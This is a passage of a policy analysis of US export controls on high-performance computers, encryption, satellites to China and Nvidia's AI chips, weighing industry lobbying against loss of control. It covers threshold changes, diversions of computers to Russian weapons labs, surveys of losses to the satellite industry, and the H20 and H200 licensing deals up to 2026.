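The rise from 195 to 190,000 is a factor of 974, or almost ten doublings in about ten years. But the civilian threshold rose by only three-quarters between October 1995 and July 1999, then fifteenfold in the next 30 months, doubling every seven or eight months on average.

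Ordinary computers improved more slowly than that. A fast Pentium III processor was rated at 1,710 MTOPS in October 1999, and most new desktop computers in 2004 were rated at 6,000 to 12,000. Performance therefore grew by a factor of 3.5 to 7 in about five years, doubling roughly every two years.

The threshold rose faster than chip speeds partly because officials kept changing the kind of machine they wanted to free from the controls. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, reviewed the controls in several reports, all titled *Export Controls*. *Export Controls* (1999) listed the machines that manufacturers expected to sell by July 2000. An Intel-based computer with four processors would reach 6,250 MTOPS and one with eight would reach 12,251, so the new limits of 6,500 and 12,300 were just high enough for both. The August 2000 limit was just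 above the 26,000 MTOPS that manufacturers expected from a newer eight-processor machine. For the January 2002 limit, officials used a 32-processor server as their standard. The threshold rose by a factor of 6.8 between those two limits. The change from eight processors to 32 accounts for a factor of four, which leaves only about 1.7 for faster chips and everything else. BIS seems to have used a similar method to set its new ceilings for China in January 2026.

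### The campaign and the Stanford study

Johnston describes the first relaxation as a victory for an industry that had lobbied throughout the 1992 election campaign and 1993. Bill Clinton had criticised President Bush for neglecting economic security and had drawn significant support from California's technology companies. In June 1993 an executive of the computer maker Sun Microsystems complained that American firms were losing sales to manufacturers in Taiwan and Korea, which were outside CoCom. That autumn the new administration announced it would raise the threshold from 195 to 2,000 MTOPS.

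The threshold settled at 1,500 instead. McLoughlin and Fergusson say Japan protested Washington's unilateral decision and refused to go higher. Johnston credits officials at the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. In both accounts, some officials thought a higher limit was still worth resisting.

The companies kept pressing for looser controls. The Council on Competitiveness, a pro-trade group, estimated that American companies lost $640 million in sales and 12,240 jobs because of the remaining controls. Campaigners against the controls often cited Cray, which had applied in 1990 for a licence to sell India a supercomputer. The deal collapsed in 1993, after India had developed its own. Supporters of the controls replied that the delay had held back India's nuclear weapons work. GAO later noted that India's Param computers ran on American microprocessors.

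In October 1995 Clinton announced the reform that created four tiers of countries and the limits of 7,000 and 2,000 MTOPS, which took effect the following January. Its main intellectual support was *Building on the Basics* (1995), a Stanford study on controllability by Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart. The Commerce and Defense Departments had commissioned the study, which came out in November, and had presumably seen its findings before the announcement.

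Goodman and his co-authors concluded that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS could no longer be controlled, and that those of 7,000 MTOPS would be beyond control by 1997. They reasoned that controls stop working about two years after a model goes on sale, because owners then start to replace their machines and the manufacturer loses track of the old ones.

In *Export Controls* (1998), GAO found no empirical evidence or analysis behind the central claim of this reasoning. The Stanford team had assumed that some computers would leak to countries of concern and that stopping the leaks would cost too much, but they had not tried to calculate the cost. Their cut-offs for factors such as size, price and numbers sold were also vague. For example, they put the number of units at which tracking becomes difficult anywhere from 200 to several thousand. They also had not assessed what China or Russia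 could do with the machines, although the departments had asked them to. The lead author told GAO that the government did not collect enough information for such an assessment.

Officials then applied the study inconsistently. They required licences to export computers of 2,000 MTOPS or more to military buyers, although according to the study, computers below 4,000 MTOPS could not be controlled. They could not explain to GAO how they had chosen the 2,000 threshold. GAO asked the Commerce Department for its other research and received none.

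These faults do not prove the Stanford conclusion wrong. The study's concerns about processors that owners could add themselves and about computers linked into clusters were reasonable, and GAO accepted this part of the analysis. But the administration acted on a forecast, and nobody had tested whether the controls were failing.

The reform cut license applications from 459 in fiscal 1995 to 125 in fiscal 1997, and approvals from 395 to 42. The department formally refused only one application in fiscal 1995, so licensing was already permissive while the written rule still looked fairly strict. In fiscal 1997 it refused six, and applicants withdrew the remaining 77 applications.

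### Diversions and the act of 1997

Under the 1996 rules, a company shipping a computer of 2,000 to 7,000 MTOPS to China or Russia had to decide for itself whether the buyer was civilian. In February 1997 Russia's minister of atomic energy, Viktor Mikhailov, announced that his ministry had bought American machines for Chelyabinsk-70, a nuclear weapons laboratory. The seller, Silicon Graphics, said the Russians had told it the computers were for environmental science. The laboratory described its nuclear weapons work on its website, and a Commerce Department directory for exporters listed it as a weapons facility.

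IBM computers reached Arzamas-16, the laboratory where Soviet scientists had designed the hydrogen bomb, in the town now called Sarov. GAO counted 17 machines, while McLoughlin and Fergusson counted 16. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty in July 1998 and paid the maximum fine of $8.5 million. The US government at first demanded the computers back, but after two years of negotiation it settled for their transfer to a commercial computing centre in the same town. In China, American officials traced a Sun computer to a military research institute in Changsha. One of Sun's distributors in Hong Kong had allegedly sold it without a licence. The computer went back to the United States in November 1997.

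Congress tightened the rules the same month, in the defence act for fiscal 1998. Exporters now had to notify the Commerce Department before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. Four departments and the arms control agency had ten days to object, and a single objection meant the exporter needed a licence. The Commerce Department also had to inspect every such computer after delivery. The president could still raise the notification level, but only after justifying the change to Congress and waiting six months. Clinton signed the act even though his administration had fought these provisions and his national security adviser had threatened a veto.

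In the 21 months to September 1997, American manufacturers sent China 77 high-performance computers without individual licences. In the 21 months after the act, the government approved 1,924 for China. The second figure includes processor upgrades and some machines that may never have shipped, but these cannot explain such a large increase. By late 1999 a single Motorola or AMD processor exceeded 2,000 MTOPS, so a limit that had once applied only to special machines now covered fairly ordinary ones. Only 48 of the Chinese approvals, or 2.5%, were licences of a kind that suggested a sensitive buyer. For India, which had tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, the share was 70%. Reviewers could still distinguish between countries, but they approved nearly everything for China.

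Inspections worked little better. China allowed none until an agreement in 1998, and after that it decided when they took place. By January 2002 the backlog had passed 700 inspections. Inspectors who did visit could confirm only that a computer was where it should be, because finding out what it was calculating would have required a costly and intrusive examination by experts.

The act itself lasted. In January 2001 Clinton said that he favoured ending computer controls altogether and was keeping them because the act required it. In May 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing the act's computer provisions. But Congress had fixed a procedure and left the threshold to the president, and in October 2000 it shortened his notice period to 60 days. People who now want Congress to write the chip controls into law must also choose whether to set the threshold in the statute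 or leave it to the executive. If they leave it to the executive, the statute may last for years without keeping the controls strict.

### How 190,000 became the limit

The last increase began in August 2001, when an industry group called the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports wrote to the Bush administration asking it to raise the threshold. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), industry representatives told defence officials that 32-processor servers would flood the market in early 2002, that China was the important long-term market, and that foreign competitors would capture it if the limit stayed at 85,000. In its report to Congress, the administration repeated the forecast and named ten companies as producers of such machines.

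GAO contacted all ten in the first half of 2002 and found that only one, Unisys, was making them. Some of the others had no plans to start. The Commerce Department had not studied foreign availability because, its officials said, industry had made its case informally. Senior officials also told GAO that the department lacked the resources for a study.

Trade at this level was tiny. In 2001 the department received 16 applications for computers of 85,000 MTOPS or more and approved 15, six of them for China. Japan had sold none of these systems to China, Russia or India. Other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the looser group that succeeded CoCom, still had a limit of 28,000 MTOPS. Defence officials told GAO that the new limit was based on the market and their view of what they could control, not on military uses. Computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS could meet 98% of the American military's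 own computing needs.

### Encryption

The encryption controls had a different purpose, which was to let American intelligence agencies keep reading foreign messages. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a string of binary digits, or bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. The law treated most encryption software as a munition. From 1992, companies could easily export mass-market programs only if the keys had no more than 40 bits, which allows about a trillion keys. A 56-bit key, the American standard for banks at the time, allows 65,536 times as many.

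The government had earlier tried to use export law against research. A National Security Agency employee informally warned an engineering society that Stanford researchers might break the law by giving a talk on public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages. The researchers consulted the university's lawyers and the talk went ahead, according to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996).

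Software companies objected that they had to either maintain a weak version for foreigners or sell the weak version to everyone. They formed a coalition with civil-liberties groups and academics, and by 1999 more than half the members of the House had co-sponsored a bill to lift most of the limits. Their best argument was foreign competition. In *International Cryptography*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (1999), an opponent of the controls, wrote that officials first said no encryption products existed outside the United States. After several studies found hundreds, the officials said these were no good. Schneier called the second claim nonsense, since most conferences in the field took place abroad.

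Phil Zimmermann's free encryption program PGP spread overseas soon after its release in 1991, despite the export controls. Exporters could legally send printed books abroad, so in 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the program's code from paper and rebuilt it. Short keys were also becoming easier to break. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, found a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a machine that had cost less than $250,000. At that rate a 40-bit key would take about three seconds.

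The controls also faced a First Amendment challenge. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, sued for the right to publish an encryption program, and in May 1999 a federal appeals panel held that source code was speech and that the licensing system unlawfully restrained it. The full court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, so it never became settled law, but the government had to consider that it could lose again.

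Officials relaxed the encryption controls in stages. At the end of 1996 they allowed exports of 56-bit encryption by companies that promised to add a way for the authorities to recover keys, and two years later they dropped that condition. On 14 January 2000 they allowed exports of retail products with keys of any length after a single technical review, except to a few countries that the US government accused of sponsoring terrorism.

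Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, describe the new rules as the result of a long tug of war that industry believed it had won. Both worked for Sun, which had also lobbied against the computer controls. In an introduction to Sun's edition of the paper, they say that seven years of effort had produced an "improved environment for Sun development and Sun marketing". The new rules survived the attacks of September 2001, as the title of their later article, *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy*, indicates. By then a reversal would have achieved little, because nobody could recall the software already in use.

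### Lobbying or lost control

Both explanations broadly fit both cases, partly because they share a cause. A product that sells in very large numbers creates an industry with a reason to lobby, and it also becomes hard to track. Telling the explanations apart requires looking at what buyers could get elsewhere, what other governments did, and whether officials went further than the technology required.

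The two cases differ on foreign availability, which the law defined as supply from abroad, without restriction, in enough quantity and of good enough quality to make the American control ineffective. Encryption met that definition, but the second of GAO's September 1998 reviews, also titled *Export Controls* (1998), found that computers did not. American companies and their subsidiaries dominated sales abroad. Of the three Japanese companies that competed worldwide, two reported no sales to tier 3 countries, and Japan and Germany had controls much like the American ones. American exporters could not name any sale in tier 3 countries that they had lost to a foreign manufacturer. GAO asked them after the 1996 relaxation, which may have ended some earlier losses, but foreign competitors had not gained much ground before then either. China's own machines probably reached about 2,500 MTOPS, and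 Russia had never built one that ran faster than 2,000.

The Commerce Department answered that foreign availability was an outdated Cold War idea, and that the test should be whether buyers could get the computing power from any source. This argument had some merit, because American companies could sell processors and other components with few restrictions, and foreigners could assemble them. But the arms control agency pointed out that the United States was helping to create foreign availability by exporting computers and parts. The technology looked uncontrollable partly because the United States had earlier decided not to control it.

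The best evidence that computers could no longer be controlled comes from clusters, which are groups of ordinary computers that share one task over a network. GAO reported in *Export Controls* (2000) that people had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, when the licensing threshold was 28,000. Networking the machines added only 10% to 30% to their cost, and universities around the world taught the necessary programming. One Indian centre that advertised such a system was on the Entity List. Two years earlier, GAO had found no evidence that computers were uncontrollable, but it now called controls on individual machines ineffective.

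Clusters performed at most about a third as well as the best purpose-built parallel computers, by one estimate from Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory. They took a lot of labour to run, and some problems could not be divided among separate machines. Industry experts put the market for the specialised computers that such problems required at about 300 a year, few enough to control. An exporting government could have stopped controlling servers and kept strict controls on these specialised computers. A Pentagon official described an idea of this kind to GAO, based on how fast a processor could reach its memory, but it was still under review.

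The limits the administration set in 2000 matched the next products American companies wanted to sell. Clustering would have been a defensible reason to raise the threshold, and the State Department relied on it in a 2002 reply to GAO, but the administration had not used it to set those limits. If it had, it would have gone straight to 70,000 or abandoned thresholds altogether. Japan in 1994 and the other Wassenaar members in 2002 faced the same technology but moved more slowly. They also had fewer computers to sell, so the comparison supports the lobbying explanation but does not prove it.

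The range between 85,000 and 190,000 MTOPS comes closest to a clean test of whether lobbying or lost control led to the relaxation. The department could easily review 16 applications a year, few companies made the new servers, and no foreign rival was selling comparable machines to China. Officials still lifted controls on that range five months after receiving a letter from the industry, so lobbying seems to be the better explanation there. Lost control explains more of the change in the lower limits, since no government could have kept a threshold of 195 MTOPS, or even 2,000, once a single desktop processor exceeded it. Technology made some relaxation unavoidable, but the companies strongly influenced its timing and extent.

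Technology explains much of why the encryption controls ended, but not when. Strong programs were circulating abroad from 1991, yet the rules lasted until 2000. The limits still had an effect during those years because most people use whatever encryption comes with their software, and much of that software had short keys. Any determined foreign buyer could already evade the controls, but ending them still took an industry coalition, a majority in the House and an adverse court ruling.

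### How AI chips compare

Clustering threatens the present controls less than it did those of the 1990s. The old rules restricted complete computers and left most of the parts free, so a buyer could assemble a forbidden machine from permitted ones. The present thresholds apply to chips, and AI developers already work with clusters, so a large system needs either thousands of controlled chips or many more weaker ones. Matching the computing power of one H100 takes almost seven H20s, plus extra electricity, cabling and engineering. Developers can get around the threshold this way, especially to run finished models, but doing so is much more expensive than adding 10% to 30% to the price of some office computers.

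The number of devices that must leak to cause harm has grown even more. The 17 computers that reached Arzamas-16 were worth having for a weapons laboratory, but 17 chips would hardly help a company train a frontier model.

Advanced AI chips have fewer critical suppliers than the computing equipment of the 1990s did. Intel, AMD and Motorola all sold processors for ordinary desktops and servers then, and a buyer could find networking equipment almost anywhere, whereas nearly all of the most advanced AI chips depend on TSMC. China's own computers of the 1990s relied on American technology that it could buy freely, but Huawei has to make its chips without the best foreign tools. Leading AI chips are also easier to control because each one sells for tens of thousands of dollars and needs a specialised data centre.

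AI chips resemble the computers that escaped controls in their size, the numbers sold and the use of resellers. The thresholds also become outdated in the same way. The main limit of 4,800 TPP has stood since October 2023, and Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card already exceeded it when the rule came out. As more consumer products pass that limit, BIS will have to either require licenses for ordinary goods or raise it, and the companies that make those products will again supply much of the information for that decision.

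## Satellites after 1999: a ban on sales to China that lasted

While the US government was loosening its controls on computers and encryption, it tightened those on commercial satellites. Since 1976 it had mostly treated satellites as weapons under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which the State Department administers. In 1996 President Clinton moved them to the Commerce Department's lighter system for dual-use goods, but Congress reversed the move, effective March 1999. In 2014 the government relaxed the rules again for most of the world but kept the ban on sales to China. *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”* (Hoffner, 2020) reports that the ban was still in force in May 2020.

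### Two rocket failures

The dispute began over satellite launches. From 1988 American companies could launch satellites on China's Long March rockets, which were cheap but closely related to its intercontinental missiles. After the Tiananmen crackdown of 1989, Congress suspended satellite exports to China for launch, though the president could waive the suspension in the national interest. According to *China* (Kan 2003), a history of the policy written for Congress, Presidents Bush and Clinton waived it 13 times, for 20 satellite projects.

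In January 1995 a Long March rocket exploded with a satellite built by the American company Hughes. In February 1996 another Long March destroyed a satellite built by Loral, also an American company. Insurers wanted outside experts to confirm what had gone wrong, so Loral set up a review committee of satellite companies. Its members interviewed more than 100 Chinese engineers and technicians with no American official present, and China received their report on the rocket's guidance system before Loral consulted the State Department. Loral maintained that the Chinese had found the fault, a bad solder joint, themselves. The Pentagon thought the committee had very likely led them to it. A Commerce Department licensing officer had approved the release of Hughes's findings without asking the State or Defense Departments. Defense officials later concluded that Hughes had pointed out serious flaws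 in how Chinese engineers modelled the forces on the rocket's nose cone.

The affair became public in April 1998, when the *New York Times* reported a criminal investigation. Loral's chairman had been the Democratic Party's largest individual donor in 1996. In February 1998 Clinton had granted a waiver for another Loral satellite, Chinasat-8, despite a Justice Department warning that it could harm a prosecution. Justice Department investigators reportedly found no evidence of corrupt influence, but by then Congress had acted. In May the House voted 364 to 54 to ban all satellite exports to China, and in June it voted 409 to 10 to create a select committee under Representative Christopher Cox.

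House and Senate negotiators dropped the outright ban from the final law and instead returned satellites to the State Department's munitions list. Clinton signed the law in October 1998 but objected to the transfer. The Cox Committee, which later accounts often credit with the change, approved its report ten weeks after he signed. It found that Loral and Hughes had broken the law and helped make Chinese rockets more reliable, which might also benefit future missiles. The Senate Intelligence Committee agreed about the possible benefits but found no evidence of American technology in the intercontinental missiles China had already deployed. It thought help from other countries had probably mattered more. Loral, Hughes and Lockheed Martin, which had a similar case, eventually settled with the State Department for a total of $65 million.

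Critics blamed the breaches on the 1996 transfer to the Commerce Department. Hoffner dates the Loral failure after the transfer, which would support the critics, but Kan's chronology dates it nine months before. The transfer therefore caused neither incident, although the Commerce Department had already licensed the Hughes satellite under earlier rules.

### How waivers stopped

The new law still allowed the president to waive the suspension, but he now had to justify each waiver in detail on 13 security and economic points and certify that exports of missile-related equipment would not measurably improve China's missiles or rockets. The waiver for Chinasat-8 was the last, and no president had sought another by December 2012, SpaceNews reported.

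Licensing became equally strict. In February 1999 the Clinton administration refused to let Hughes export a satellite for a $450 million project because it feared the Chinese military would use the satellite. In January 2001 the State Department returned Loral's application for Chinasat-8 without a decision. Chinese rockets made four commercial launches in 1998 and none from 2000 to 2002.

The controls did more to stop China from launching American satellites than from using them, because Chinese state companies could still use them through Hong Kong. AsiaSat, an operator there that was partly owned by a Chinese state company, ordered a satellite from Hughes in 2000, and an American rocket launched it from Florida in 2003. Another Hong Kong operator, APT, had planned to launch a Loral satellite from China. Loral bought a half share in the satellite, and the two companies booked a launch with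 a Californian firm instead. Kan noted that if Loral kept control of the satellite and leased it to APT, it might need neither a licence nor a waiver.

### What the industry lost

The best-known evidence of harm is a survey BIS carried out in early 2007 for the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007). Of the 274 companies and business units surveyed, 202 replied. They reported that ITAR had cost them $2.35 billion in foreign sales from 2003 to 2006, about 17% of their actual foreign sales but little more than 1% of their total sales. The State Department had refused fewer than 1% of their applications. The companies mostly blamed delay, since approval to share technical information with a foreign customer took more than three months on average.

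A later and larger survey, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry “Deep Dive” Assessment* (2014), found smaller losses. Of the 3,780 organisations that replied, 995 had used the export control system for space products. About a third of those reported lost sales, worth between $988 million and $2 billion over the four years to 2012.

Both totals are companies' own estimates of deals they did not make, and the companies wanted looser rules. BIS also had a stake in the reform under discussion, which would give it control of most of the licensing. The respondents' comments are more convincing than the totals because they describe particular decisions. One company turned down an order for magnets from a Canadian satellite supplier because it could not tell whether the rules covered them. Another said that customers in allied countries treated it as "the supplier of last choice".

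Campaigners for reform also pointed to the American share of the world market, but the size of the fall depends on how one measures it:

| American share of | Earlier period | Later period |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite manufacturing revenue | 63% (1996–98) | 42% (2002–06) |
| Commercial communications satellites launched | 84% (1994–98) | 65% (2002–06) |
| Of these, satellites in geosynchronous orbit | 72% (1994–98) | 62% (2002–06) |
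| American and European orders for geosynchronous satellites | 76% (1997) | 45% (2000) |

People usually quote the revenue figures, sometimes ending at 41%, the figure BIS gave for 2002 to 2005. These include satellites built for governments, so military spending affects them. The count of all commercial satellites starts unusually high because American companies had just built dozens of small ones for the Iridium and Globalstar telephone networks. Satellites in geosynchronous orbit, which stay above one point on the Earth, are large and expensive and give a fairer comparison. The fall for these satellites was ten points.

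The order figures come from the industry's association but are probably the best evidence that the 1999 rules did some damage. Customers order a satellite two or three years before its launch, so orders respond to a new rule much sooner than revenue does. Orders from American manufacturers fell from 19 to 13, while the combined American and European total rose from 25 to about 29, so a general slump in demand cannot explain the fall. But 1997 was a peak year for American manufacturers, and with so few orders, a handful of contracts can change the American share considerably.

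### "ITAR-free" satellites

Under ITAR, a single American component made a whole foreign satellite subject to American export rules, as the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs' *U.S. Export Control Reform* explains. From 2002, the French company Alcatel Space responded by marketing satellites as "ITAR-free", meaning they contained no controlled American parts. Buyers could avoid the State Department's delays and launch on cheap Chinese rockets. According to *The effects of export control on the space industry*, a 2006 essay in The Space Review, Alcatel's market share rose from about 10% in 1998 to over 20% in 2004. The essay also estimated that Chinese orders placed with European and Israeli companies had cost American manufacturers $1.5 billion to $3 billion.

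Reformers cited these satellites as proof that the controls were creating foreign competitors. Hoffner thinks the effect was greatly exaggerated. By his account, the American share of manufacturing revenue was returning to its earlier level by 2009 and reached a record 69% in 2013, while ITAR still applied. Studies that blamed the rules usually relied on figures that ended in 2008 or earlier. They also treated 1996 to 1998 as their period of light regulation, although many of the satellites launched in those years had been sold under ITAR in the early 1990s.

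His rival explanation for the fall in between is that the telecoms industry crashed soon after the rules changed. Iridium and Globalstar went bankrupt, and another American company, Teledesic, cancelled its planned network. World commercial launches fell from 35 in 2000 to 16 in 2001. American manufacturers had depended heavily on these networks, so the crash would have cut their share as well as their sales. The Space Review's essay argues that ITAR did serious damage but concedes that the downturn played a part.

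According to Hoffner, the ITAR-free satellites themselves mattered little too. The first launched in April 2005, and the industry records revenue in the year of launch, so they can hardly explain the earlier fall in American revenue share. By 2013 Thales Alenia Space, Alcatel's successor, had abandoned the product. State Department investigators also found that its most profitable ITAR-free model, the Spacebus 4000, had contained controlled American parts all along. Suppliers such as Aeroflex, in New York, had sold them without the necessary licences.

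That discovery undermines the idea that Europe had learned to do without American components. The label could still hurt American manufacturers, though, because they lost the business of customers who chose a Spacebus to avoid ITAR, whatever parts it contained. The discovery is also awkward for supporters of the embargo, since any of these satellites launched on a Chinese rocket took controlled parts to China.

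The recovery to 69% is strong evidence against the claim that ITAR was driving American companies out of the market for good. It is weaker evidence that the rules did no commercial harm, because the share might have been higher without them and the figure seems to come from the same revenue series that includes government satellites. Hoffner also offers little evidence against the complaints of component makers. In the 2014 survey, 257 respondents said that export controls had encouraged foreign customers to design out or avoid American products. The 2007 study described a European star tracker, an instrument that helps a satellite keep its orientation, whose makers had replaced its American components with others, some of them French. American companies probably lost some orders because of the rules, especially from China and for parts, but much of the large fall in market share had other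 causes, and the fall did not last.

### The reform that left China out

By 2012 the Obama administration wanted to return ordinary communications satellites to Commerce Department control, but it lacked the power. According to the White House's *Release of National Security Report on Revising U.S. Export Controls on Satellites*, satellites were the only items the president could not take off the munitions list, because the 1998 act had put them there. That April the Departments of Defense and State's *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012) recommended the change. The departments argued that other advanced space powers already treated such satellites as dual-use goods and that sales to allies carried little risk, but they wanted to keep the existing restrictions for countries of concern.

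Congress agreed on both points. An act that Obama signed in January 2013 gave him back the authority to reclassify satellites but banned their export to China, North Korea and state sponsors of terrorism. A president could still waive the ban case by case after notifying Congress, though with a presumption of denial. The new rules took effect on 10 November 2014, according to the Office of Space Commerce. Kevin Wolf, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, later said that the law had allowed the reform only if the embargo stayed unchanged. The embargo covered all American content, even a trivial part inside a foreign satellite. China's commerce ministry said it was "deeply disappointed and dissatisfied", Inside Defense reported.

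### Why the ban lasted

Statute explains much of this, most directly for the general ITAR rules. Bills to return satellites to the Commerce Department failed in 2000 and 2001, and none passed until 2013. Congress had let the president set the threshold for computers, and he kept raising it, but it named satellites in the law itself, so officials could not change the rule overnight at an industry group's request. The law also could not adapt, and for more than a decade satellites that broadcast television to allied countries stayed on the same list as missiles.

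The China ban is different because presidents could have waived it at any time. The suspension enacted after Tiananmen was also a statute, and presidents waived it repeatedly until 1998. Waivers became politically riskier after Loral, because any president who signed one would have had to defend it in writing to a Congress that had just spent a year investigating the last one. This suggests that if the chip controls were written into law with a waiver, their strictness would depend on how reluctant presidents were to use it.

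The scandal clearly contributed to that reluctance, but computer exports had scandals too, such as the discovery of American machines in Russian nuclear weapons laboratories, and the limits on those exports still rose. One difference is how much the companies stood to gain from China. All foreign sales together brought in only about 6% to 10% of the surveyed space companies' revenue each year from 2003 to 2006, while defence work at home brought in more than a third. A company that relies on the Pentagon has good reason not to campaign for exports to the Chinese military's suppliers. Computer makers, by contrast, had told officials that China was their most important long-term market.

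The industry also had more to gain from easier sales to allied countries, where most of its customers were, and it could win that relief if it gave up on China. Mike Gold, an executive at the American company Bigelow Aerospace, made this argument in 2010, advising reformers to "completely take China off the table". The House bill of 2001 had already made a similar concession by leaving satellites for Chinese launch under the State Department. Once the 2014 rules took effect, the companies had much less to complain about, and few organised groups opposed the remaining ban.

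### Whether it worked

The ban's narrowest aim was to stop American engineers from helping China improve its rockets. In that sense it worked, because Chinese rockets no longer carried American satellites and so American engineers no longer reviewed their failures. But the ban came late. China reported 27 consecutive successful launches from October 1996 to the end of 2002, a run that began more than two years before the 1999 rules, so either American advice had already improved the rockets or China had not needed it.

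China built a satellite industry despite the ban. In 1993, before the embargo, its main satellite academy already hoped to sell world-standard satellites by 2000. In 2000 China launched its first military communications satellite and the first test satellite of BeiDou, its alternative to GPS. In 2001 Alcatel agreed to supply parts for a large new Chinese communications satellite, the DFH-4. By 2006 China had sold satellites of this type to Nigeria and Venezuela, which, according to The Space Review, were wary of American export rules.

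The ban may still have slowed this progress, since China had to rely on European parts and its own designs. But European companies could supply much of what American companies could not, and their governments did not treat ordinary communications satellites as weapons. In 2020, Hoffner listed the ban's effect on China's pace as a subject for further research. He suspected that the United States was by then giving up sales unnecessarily, because China's space programme, in its infancy in the 1990s, was advancing rapidly without them.

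## Nvidia's sales to China from 2022 to 2026

Congress had named satellites in a statute, so for more than a decade officials could not relax those rules on their own. The rules on AI chips for China have instead come from BIS and the White House, and they have changed direction repeatedly. Nvidia had more at stake in them than any other company. At first it redesigned its chips to fit the limits, and later its chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued the company's case to President Trump. In January 2026 BIS made it possible to sell China a chip with almost seven times the computing performance of the one it had blocked in April 2025. Nvidia stopped shipping the faster chip ten months later.

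### Chips built to the limit

On 26 August 2022, six weeks before the first China-wide controls, the US government notified Nvidia by letter that its A100 and H100 chips now needed a licence for export to China. BIS can use such letters to impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately, without publishing a rule. Nvidia told investors that about $400 million of sales that quarter were at risk.

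Nvidia won back those sales by modifying its chips, without having to persuade officials to loosen the controls. By November 2022 it was offering the A800, a version of the A100 whose slower chip-to-chip connection kept it outside the October 2022 controls. In March 2023 it confirmed that it had also made the H800, a version of the H100 with the connection speed cut from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second. DeepSeek trained V3, the model behind its breakthrough, on 2,048 H800s.

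BIS closed this gap in October 2023. The new thresholds were due to take effect in mid-November, but on 23 October the government told Nvidia that they applied to its main data-centre chips immediately. Details of the H20 emerged within weeks. In December Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, warned that if a company redesigned a chip around a limit in a way that let China do AI, she would control it the next day. She did not control the H20, and Nvidia sold it throughout 2024. Analysts estimated that year's sales at about a million chips, which would equal some 150,000 H100s in computing performance.

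Nvidia's annual reports show what happened to its business in China, including Hong Kong, over these years:

| Fiscal year ending in January | Revenue from China | Share of Nvidia's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $7.1 billion | 26% |
| 2023 | $5.8 billion | 21% |
| 2024 | $10.3 billion | 17% |
| 2025 | $17.1 billion | 13% |

These figures include gaming chips and are based on the customer's billing address, so they are only a rough guide to AI chip sales. Even so, Nvidia's sales to China more than doubled between the first and last of these years, although the controls had been in force for over two years by then. China's share of revenue halved because sales elsewhere grew much faster. The first two rounds of rules presumably slowed Nvidia's growth in China, but they did not shrink its business there.

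### The H20 ban and its reversal

DeepSeek's success in January 2025 revived calls to restrict the H20. Huang met Trump, the new president, at the White House on 31 January and attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club, in early April. On 9 April NPR reported that the administration had shelved its plan to restrict the chip after Huang promised new investment in American data centres.

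That same day, officials told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence. Five days later they added that the requirement would last indefinitely. They again acted by letter, without changing the published thresholds. The letter also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or connection speed, so Nvidia could not simply design around the restriction a third time. The government said it acted because the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

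Before the letter arrived, Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter. It could not ship another $2.5 billion in the same quarter, and it expected to lose about $8 billion in sales in the next. It also took a charge of $4.5 billion for chips it had already made and supplies it had promised to buy. The charge was large because Nvidia had designed the H20 for China, and few customers elsewhere wanted a deliberately weakened chip. One customer outside China bought about $650 million worth that summer, which let Nvidia reverse $180 million of the charge.

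Huang then campaigned publicly against the export controls, calling them a failure in May and saying that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% over four years. David Sacks was making a similar argument inside the White House. On 10 July Huang met Trump again, and on 14 July Nvidia announced that the US government had assured it of licences for the H20.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave a different explanation, linking the decision to trade talks with China over rare earths. The two accounts are compatible, since the president wanted something to offer Beijing and had just heard from Huang that this concession would also help an American company.

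### Fifteen per cent of revenue

Three weeks later Nvidia still had no licences. Huang met Trump again on 6 August. The Financial Times reported that BIS began issuing the licences two days later, and that in exchange Nvidia and its competitor AMD had agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from the licensed chips. Trump confirmed the agreement on 11 August. He said he had asked for 20% and Huang had bargained him down.

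The arrangement never became a rule. In its next quarterly report, Nvidia said officials expected to receive 15% or more of the revenue but had not published a rule requiring it. It warned investors that such a demand could expose the company to lawsuits.

The US government's 15% share of H20 sales to China also brought in almost nothing. Nvidia sold no H20s to customers in China in the quarter to July and only about $50 million worth in the quarter to 26 October, because Beijing was by then discouraging purchases. The government's share of that $50 million would come to $7.5 million. Although Nvidia had persuaded Washington to allow the sales, they were only about 1% of what it had sold in the quarter before the ban.

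### The H200 and the import tariff

Nvidia next sought to sell China a reduced version of Blackwell, the generation after Hopper. Trump met President Xi Jinping in South Korea on 30 October 2025. The Wall Street Journal reported that Lutnick, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, had advised him beforehand against offering Blackwell. According to ABC News, Trump said afterwards that he and Xi had discussed Chinese purchases of American chips but not the most advanced Blackwells.

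Huang met Trump in Washington on 3 December 2025. On 8 December, Trump announced a compromise under which Nvidia could sell the H200, the best of the Hopper chips, to approved Chinese customers if 25% of the proceeds went to the United States. BIS issued the rule that put this into practice in January 2026. The rule followed months of lobbying by Huang, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne.

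Trump called the 25% a tariff, and this time the government did collect it as one. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips would not normally pass through the United States on their way to China. But the January rule requires an independent laboratory in the United States to test them first, so they enter the country as imports and the government charges 25% at the border. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), the purpose of the detour is to collect the tariff.

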